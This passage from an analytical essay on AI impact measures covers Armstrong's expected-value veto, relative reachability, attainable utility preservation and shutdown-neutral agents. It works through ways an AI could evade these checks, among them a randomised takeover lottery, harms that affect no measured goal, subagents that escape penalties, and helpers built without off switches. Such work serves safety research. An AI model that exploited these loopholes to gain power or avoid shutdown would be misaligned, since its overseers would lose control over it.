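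Suppose there is only one goal, v, which a maximiser would bring to +100 and a minimiser to −100. If the default is 0, the designer gives each an even chance, since 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. If the default is 40, the designer gives the maximiser a chance of 0.7. In both cases Δv is 0 and a takeover is certain. The verifier has no objection, and may prefer the lottery to no AI at all, because every possible winner also gives some weight to u.

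With several goals, the designer has to allow for the effect of each winner on the others. Suppose two goals concern paperclips and clean rivers, both with a default of 0:

| Winner | Probability | Paperclip score | River score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 0.3 | 100 | −20 |
| Paperclip minimiser | 0.2 | −100 | −20 |
| Clean-river maximiser | 0.3 | −20 | 100 |
| Clean-river minimiser | 0.2 | −20 | −100 |
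| Expected score | | 0 | 0 |

Taylor added that some tickets might have to go to agents with a mixture of two goals, but she didn't think this changed much. The winner would very probably pursue something far from human values.

A soft minimum over the goals in V can't detect the lottery, because the expected change is zero for every goal, and the minimum, the maximum and the average of a list of zeros are all zero. The scheme loses the information earlier, when it averages +100 and −100 within a single goal.

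Whether a verifier would accept the lottery depends on what it expects by default. A verifier that is sure to win control after its release expects v to reach 100. A lottery with even odds of +100 and −100 would lower that expectation to 0, so the verifier would veto it. But S(u) could wait to see whether anybody releases a verifier, stand aside if so, and hold the lottery if not. Every verifier would then expect v to reach 100 and would allow the design. Since nobody ever releases a verifier, the lottery would go ahead.

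### Looking at more than the average

A limit on variance would rule out the simple lottery. Suppose that v has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 without S(u). The lottery raises the variance to 100² = 10,000. To keep it at 25, the designer would have to cut the chance of a takeover to at most 25/10,000, or 1 in 400. The limit protects less the more uncertain v already was. If a v-maximiser or a v-minimiser was going to take over anyway, at even odds, the lottery leaves the distribution of v unchanged, including its mean and variance.

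Another possible test, already on Armstrong's list, is whether knowing if S(u) exists helps predict the future. Suppose the chance that some agent takes over the world is 1 per cent without S(u) and 100 per cent with it. Knowing whether S(u) exists is then extremely useful for prediction. The lottery therefore fails this test, although it meets the requirement that S(u) hardly change the expected value of v. The veto enforces only the expected-value requirement.

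Armstrong and Levinstein offer several ways to make such a test precise, with different results for the lottery. One compares the probability of each coarse-grained state of the world, w, with and without the AI, and takes the largest gap:

R = max |P(w | X) − P(w | ¬X)|

With two tickets, the gap is close to one half. With a million equally likely tickets, each leading to a different state, each gap is at most about one in a million, even though a takeover is still certain. Adding up the gaps would reveal the takeover.

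Their measure with background facts depends on how S(u) makes the draw. If it uses the last digit of a stock index, that digit exists whether or not S(u) does, so adding it to the facts reveals the winner and a gap of 100. If S(u) tosses its own coin, there is no toss under ¬X, so the result can't be one of the facts and the gap stays at zero.

A third measure is based on how easily somebody could later detect that the AI had been on. An ideal predictor receives a growing random sample of data from, say, 50 years in the future. The measure is the share of the data it needs before the expected ratio of the sample's probabilities under X and ¬X, in either direction, exceeds 10. A small share means a large impact. Any winner of the lottery would leave traces nearly everywhere, so a small sample would reveal a takeover. If takeovers had a probability of 1 per cent under ¬X, that discovery alone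 would give a ratio of 100. If the probability were 50 per cent, it would give a ratio of only 2, and the predictor would need other evidence.

These tests can also distinguish the lottery from the breakfast that swings a close election, which Armstrong and Levinstein want to permit. Alice and Bob would have had roughly the same chances of winning the election without the AI. The lottery's winner is just as unpredictable, but the lottery changes the range of likely futures from ordinary ones to takeovers.

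Taylor tentatively proposed fixing this by assigning each v the probability that a future singleton will have that goal, and trusting that human values are likely enough to count. Armstrong had hoped to do without that knowledge. This scheme is the satisficer recipe that he later doubted, though he gives no reason in his index.

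## Side effects that the class of goals can miss

Taylor's lottery passes because its effects on each goal cancel out on average. An AI can also pass because its effects have no bearing on any of the goals. S(u) can do this without a clever plan, just by damaging something that affects neither u nor any goal in V.

### What an agent wants to change and what it changes in passing

Causal diagrams can separate the changes an agent has a reason to make from those that are only side effects of its work. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot influence it. The lecturer therefore has a control incentive on attendance and on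 the results, but none on illness.

An older definition asked whether the agent would benefit from setting a variable by magic. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring it about. The newer definition counts only what the agent's decision can affect. Let W be a variable, U the agent's utility and c the information it has when it decides. There is a control incentive on W if, for every optimal policy, we can find a possible c and an alternative decision d such that

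E(U with W replaced by W_d | c) ≠ E(U | c)

Here W_d is the value W would have had under d. The agent still makes its optimal decision, and only W is set to W_d. If this changes the expected utility, the decision affects utility at least partly through W. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, because controlling W is a means of getting utility. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through W to the utility.

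Suppose S(u) makes 20 staples if it pumps cooling water from a river and 5 if it doesn't. Pumping lowers the river from 10 metres to 2. To check for an incentive on the river, we imagine that the pump runs but the river stays at 10 metres. S(u) still makes 20 staples, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the river, even though its pumping lowers the water level.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, impact incentive, for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps it get utility or is only a side effect. S(u) has an impact incentive on the river. A designer can remove an instrumental control incentive by cutting every path from the variable to the utility, but the path from the decision to the variable remains.

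*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) recommends removing the incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world, where that incentive would be dangerous. The paper adds that this leads to safe outcomes only if those parts are also stable, meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to be bad. It compares a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens for somebody who presses the right spots but presumably stays shut if somebody bumps into it. A river with a pump in it is not stable in this sense.

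The redesigned recommender system predicts clicks from users' original opinions, which can stop it from choosing posts for their power to change those opinions. Suppose a reader follows each of five links to cat posts with probability 0.5, and leaves the site the first time she declines. If the five links are to panda posts instead, she follows the first with probability 0.4, but that post makes her so fond of pandas that she follows all the rest. The expected number of clicks is 0.97 for cats and 5 × 0.4 = 2 for pandas, so a system that maximises actual clicks shows her pandas. The redesigned system ignores the change in her opinions, so it predicts only 0.66 clicks for pandas and shows her cats.

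If she initially liked pandas a little more and followed the first link with probability 0.6, the redesigned system would predict 1.38 clicks from pandas. It would then show her pandas and change her opinions without any incentive to do so. The method can also fail if another variable carries the same information as the opinions. If a fondness for pandas always shows up in a reader's searches, a system trained on past readers might predict clicks from the searches and keep steering her.

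### Harm that changes no goal in V

Armstrong's test doesn't depend on motives. If S(u) takes 30 units of material from M(v), the loss is 30 paperclips whether S(u) uses the material or spills it. The test therefore covers side effects in principle, but only those that change the score of at least one goal in V. Suppose S(u) wipes out a species of songbird, and no goal in V depends on the birds or on anything they affect. Then E(v|X) = E(v|¬X) for every v, so every gap is zero, and any method of combining the gaps also gives zero.

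Losing the birds can affect a goal that doesn't mention them. If the birds eat insects that damage crops, their loss makes a goal about grain harder to achieve. A designer can therefore hope that a broad V covers many harms nobody thought of. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a class of goals that probably includes the goals people have or might have, and then adding a variety of others as a precaution. But the designer would then have to trust that system's judgement of what people care about.

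In the comments on *Creating a satisficer*, where Armstrong proposed the veto, Taylor gave a more disturbing example. If an AI's ontology (the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world) contains no high-level mental concepts, Taylor argued, the AI could lobotomise everyone without changing the score of any goal expressed in that ontology. A goal about the number of human bodies would score the same before and after. The AI might even do something similar without visibly altering the brain.

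Armstrong's point that M(v) would face less human opposition was partly a reply to this example. Suppose people can normally keep 40 of the 100 units of material away from M(v), so it makes 60 paperclips. After the lobotomies, it makes 100. The lobotomies therefore change the outcome by 40 paperclips, even though v counts only paperclips. Armstrong wanted to show that lobotomising everyone has a large expected impact without having to define "lobotomise".

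This is a good reply for harms that weaken human resistance, but it depends on how strong M(v) is. An unrestrained M(v) that fills all the space within its reach might overcome human resistance anyway. It would then make 100 paperclips in both cases, and the gap would disappear. Armstrong's suggested benchmark, a weak maximiser that people can easily thwart, would be more useful here.

The harm also counts as a gain for M(v), so a test that looked only for losses would approve the lobotomies. In the veto scheme, the verifier would favor them because it expects to pursue v later with nobody in its way. Only the designer, M(u − v), could object, because its goal favors low v.

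S(u) could also cancel the gain by leaving behind machines that keep the same 40 units from M(v). Other harms don't weaken resistance at all. An AI that took away people's capacity for joy might leave them just as good at guarding metal. Harming animals wouldn't weaken resistance either, because the animals never kept resources from M(v).

Taylor thought the design could still be useful for cautious work if the designer already had the right concepts, or at least assigned them a significant probability.

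### Twenty billion questions

If nobody can list what matters, a designer might constrain so many ordinary facts that an AI couldn't do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein call this "twenty billion questions". The penalty, applied earlier to Taylor's lottery, is the largest difference between any coarse-grained state's probability under X and its probability under ¬X.

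The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. 300 yes-or-no questions define about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, which is more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the permitted region as a box with a side for every variable, and hope that every state in it is safe. Millions or billions of variables should make it very hard for the AI to find a harmful plan that stays inside the box.

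Nobody has to measure all these variables, because the AI only estimates how likely their values are. The definitions can also be crude. "The closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange" could mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire. If the exchange no longer existed, the signal would be noise, but the comparison between X and ¬X would still make sense. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the method has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

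Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give a version for step-by-step models. The designer chooses N functions φ₁ to φ_N, each of which assigns a number to a state, and compares the actual state s with the baseline state b:

impact = E[max |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|]

where the maximum covers all N functions. They also describe a problem with measuring physical change. An AI might work out that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that a designer has to specify which changes people care about, at least roughly. More variables don't remove this need, because each one also needs a scale.

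The variables serve the same purpose as the goals in V, and any of them could be turned into a goal, such as keeping the pressure in Dhaka high. Both lists must leave out anything too closely tied to X. The questions would still miss the lobotomies if none of the billions of answers depended on what people think and feel, though in practice the lobotomies would probably make the stock exchange behave rather differently.

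A strict penalty on impact also rules out useful effects, so Armstrong and Levinstein consider exemptions. In one, the AI tries to pick the best of a thousand stocks, and a random process makes the pick if the AI is off. The designers make an announcement if the chosen stock outperforms all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without the AI. The penalty then compares only worlds in which the announcement occurs. A good pick no longer counts as impact, but a takeover still does, because the world would then look different from one in which the random process happened to pick the best stock. In a simpler version, the designers exempt the content of the AI's message. This still blocks other routes of influence, but the message remains as dangerous as before because the designers have deliberately left it outside the penalty.

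### Keeping states within reach

Other measures look at what remains possible after an action. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Naiff and Goel define the reachability of state z from state s as

reach(s, z) = the highest expected value of γⁿ

where n is the number of steps from s to z and γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

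The simplest penalty is 1 − reach(s, b), which depends on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state b. But it gives the maximum penalty of 1 to every irreversible action, so breaking a cup counts as much as destroying a city. Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all N states:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right side of a room containing a vase. In one step, it can switch sides or break the vase, which nobody can mend. There are four states, because the robot can be on either side and the vase can be intact or broken. In the baseline, the robot is on the left and the vase is intact.

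| State z | Reachability from the baseline | After moving right | After breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, intact | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Right, broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty | | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

Breaking the vase makes two states unreachable and carries ten times the penalty of moving, which the robot can reverse in one step. The designer doesn't have to say that vases matter. But the penalty gives every state equal weight, so it depends on how finely the designer describes the world. A description that left out the vase would contain only two states, and breaking the vase would carry no penalty.

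### Keeping goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation is the penalty in Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency*, which covers a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. If Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent can expect to achieve on goal i after action a, and ∅ is doing nothing, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(∅)|

Because the numerator is an absolute value, the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Suppose S(u) has 30 units of material, and the two auxiliary goals are paperclips and staples. The table applies the same scale to a penalty that, like relative reachability, counts only losses.

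| Action | Paperclips it could make | Staples it could make | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for gains and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Acquire 20 more units | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Throw away 20 units | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Build a machine that makes only staples | 0 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Relative reachability lets an agent grow more powerful as long as it doesn't lose options, while attainable utility preservation also discourages it from gathering power. Naiff and Goel show that both are cases of one formula, a weighted sum of changes in what the agent could achieve. The two methods differ in which goals they include, how they weight them, and how they treat gains in the agent's ability to achieve them.

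V has a similar purpose, since it consists of many goals unrelated to the AI's task. But these measures depend on what the AI itself could achieve, whereas Armstrong's test depends on what M(v) could achieve. If S(u) takes M(v)'s 30 units, S(u)'s options grow, and relative reachability may show no loss.

The auxiliary goals also don't have to fully meet assumption A.6. Relative reachability includes a goal for every state, and some of those states differ only in the condition of the AI. If both worlds in the comparison contain a running AI, a goal's 50-point bonus for X applies in both and cancels out. The bonus doesn't cancel out in Armstrong's comparison between X and ¬X.

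A few random goals worked in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, which is encouraging for preventing damage to things an agent can use, like the vase. The songbirds and the lobotomies are harder cases because they may barely affect what the agent can do. Naiff and Goel treat the formal definitions as illustrations and first steps, and do not expect them to apply directly to real problems. One reader of Armstrong's later posts expected complex environments to require measures built around their particular features, while another said there was already evidence that simple measures scale.

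### What counts as doing nothing

All these measures need a baseline, and Naiff and Goel compare three.

| Baseline | What the agent compares its results with | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent has a reason to undo changes made by people and nature |
| Initial inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to undo its own earlier effects, even when that does harm |
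| Future inaction | The world if the agent stops acting now | Stopping may itself be harmful |

The starting state is a poor baseline for measuring side effects in any world that changes by itself. An agent penalized for differences from that state might stop children from growing because they were shorter when it started.

Armstrong and Levinstein's ¬X is an initial inaction baseline. Suppose an AI drains a marsh and people build houses there. Without the AI there would still be a marsh, so flooding the houses would bring the world closer to the baseline. Still, it is good for an AI to undo some of its effects. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it before leaving. They suggest that an incentive to reverse recent effects may be useful, but that reversing old ones is more dangerous because other people have made plans around them.

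Attainable utility preservation compares each action with a baseline of doing nothing from that point on, recalculated at every step. Marshes drained long ago are therefore part of the baseline. But when a self-driving car enters a bend, doing nothing means crashing, so crashing counts as harmless. Comparing outcomes only one step ahead also misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it five steps later, the vase is still intact at the next step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates the agent doing nothing for several steps after the action and compares the result at each step with what would have happened without the action.

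### Why nobody can simply ban subagents

These penalties apply to one agent, so the agent might build a helper, or subagent, to which they don't apply. Subagents are hard to define, and Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* lists candidates besides corporations and piles of rocks. A thousand bits of code on different computers might form a subagent if they exchange occasional messages. So might an idea that spreads through the human population and turns everyone into its helpers.

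Even a definition that classified all of these correctly could leave a loophole. Armstrong imagines an alien agent on an asteroid that will optimise the solar system if, and only if, it detects no subagent on Earth. An AI could then get powerful help by obeying a ban on subagents.

In the same post, he preferred to limit influence regardless of who exercises it. A low-impact AI might still build helpers, but they couldn't do much. He worried that if the definition of influence had a flaw, helpers already in place could exploit it. He thought the most promising option was to require that nobody could later detect that the AI had been on, because the AI would then have to remove its helpers along with its other traces.

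### How a helper gets around the penalty

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) applies the problem to the newer measures. In its example, a robot called A gets a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A red button is there only to measure A's power. A gets a penalty for becoming better able to get a robot onto the red button than it would have been if it had never acted.

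Suppose A starts eight squares from the red button and γ is 0.9. Its ability to reach the red button is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The short path to the blue button passes one square from the red one, where A's ability would rise to 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.47. If the penalty has a large enough weight, A will take a long detour instead.

But A can also build a helper and send it down the short corridor. A stays eight squares from the red button, so its ability remains 0.43 and the penalty remains zero, even when the helper is right next to the button. This works only if A gives up control of the helper. If A could shout "go south", its ability would rise to about 0.9, and the penalty would return.

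Under this baseline, the penalty still limits what the helper does, though it no longer limits what the helper is able to do. If the short corridor ran over the red button, A could get a robot onto the button by waiting, so its ability to do that would rise as the helper approached. Armstrong remarked that building the helper turns attainable utility preservation into something closer to twenty billion questions.

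Even that limit can disappear if the designer recalculates the baseline at each step. A programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then act without restriction. While A builds the helper and switches it on, A's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its ability to reach the button doesn't change. A then does nothing forever, and because the penalty compares A's actions with doing nothing, it is zero from then on.

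In another example, from *Appendix*, the helper becomes much more powerful than A. The corridor to the blue button has alcoves along it, and a robot that enters one permanently gains the ability to teleport. Only a teleporting robot can reach the red button. Without a helper, A zigzags down the corridor and keeps two moves away from every alcove, so its power never grows. With a helper, A stays at home while the helper walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button. A prefers this plan if building the helper saves at least three turns.

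Penalising losses in A's ability as well as gains doesn't necessarily help. The helper can promise to teleport A to the red button after two turns if A ever asks, which keeps A's ability at its original level even though A never asks. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but always having a bank card.

### Limits on losing power hold up better

Suppose the penalty applies only when A becomes less able to reach the red button, and the helper has no legs. If A gives its legs to the helper, A can no longer reach the button, so it incurs the penalty. A can avoid this by building a helper that obeys orders, because A could then order the helper onto the button. But then A has kept the ability that the designer wanted to preserve.

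*Subagents and impact measures* concludes that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. Armstrong thought this damaged attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to keep many states within the agent's reach, and it still does. Attainable utility preservation is also meant to stop the agent from gathering power, and a helper largely defeats that aim. A reader pointed out that relative reachability has the same formal weakness against excess power, but was never intended to limit it.

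A designer might want to add the helper's abilities to A's. Armstrong asks how this would work if the helper were a boulder that A had set rolling past the red button. Physics determines the boulder's path, so we can't sensibly ask how well it could reach the button if it decided to. But a hard-wired program determines the helper's path just as firmly.

Another reader considered removing the comparison with inaction, so that the formula would penalize A for any improvement in anyone's ability to reach the button. This change would cover helpers, but it would also give A a reason to stop people from getting better at anything, because the formula doesn't distinguish helpers from people.

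Armstrong concluded that the difficulty doesn't depend on subagents. These penalties depend on what an agent could do, so the agent can reduce them by restricting its own future actions. In the first example, A could fix its legs so that it couldn't turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button without being able to step aside onto it.

M(v) offers some protection against this, because the importance test doesn't depend on what S(u) can do. If a helper uses 30 units of material, M(v) makes 30 fewer paperclips, whoever built the helper. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 measure of human power should have the same advantage, because it depends on which goals people can attain. But S(u) could program a helper to stand aside whenever M(v) exists, much as A's helper waits for a request that never comes. Armstrong's requirement that X should matter about equally with and without M(v)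 addresses this, provided that the goals in V depend on what the helper does when M(v) is absent.

### Would a neutral agent build helpers that resist shutdown?

Thornley's proposal to train agents to have no preferences between longer and shorter lives (POST) faces a similar objection. An agent might build subagents that won't let people shut them down, and then allow its own shutdown. Thornley concedes that it is hard to make sure an agent always prefers subagents that people can shut down, but he gives two reasons for optimism.

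The easiest way for an artificial agent to make another is to copy its own parameters, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable subagent that isn't neutral, the agent would have to change the parameters in the right way, probably by training. It would then face the problem of getting a new AI to do what it wants, and people could watch for such training and penalise it.

His other reason is that a neutral agent won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely. It therefore won't put any effort into hiding its subagents for that purpose, so people will probably notice them.

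Both reasons are persuasive for subagents that resemble the original agent. But Armstrong's helper could be as simple as a machine that walks in a straight line, which needs no training and has no preferences about shutdown. An agent may also have other reasons for secrecy. If competitors would steal its material, it could benefit from hiding its factories no matter how long it runs, and people would have trouble finding them too.

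A more basic difficulty is that POST concerns the agent's own shutdown, and a helper can keep producing after the agent is shut down. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip in a short life and three in a long one. An ordinary copy would add two paperclips before people switched it off. A helper without an off switch would add five, but removing the switch uses one paperclip's worth of material.

| Option | Paperclips if the agent has a short life | Paperclips if it has a long life |
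|---|---|---|
| No helper | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary copy | 3 | 5 |
| Helper without an off switch | 5 | 7 |

The last option is best for both lengths, so a neutral agent chooses it. If removing the switch used up four paperclips' worth of material, the totals would be 2 and 4, and the agent would prefer the ordinary copy. Thornley's argument about training is a reason to expect removal to use a lot of resources, but the amount depends on the kind of helper the agent needs.

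Even perfect copies don't solve the problem of influence. Suppose S(u) uses 30 units of material and makes two copies of itself that each use another 30. All three will let people switch them off, but until somebody does, M(v) has 10 units left instead of 70.
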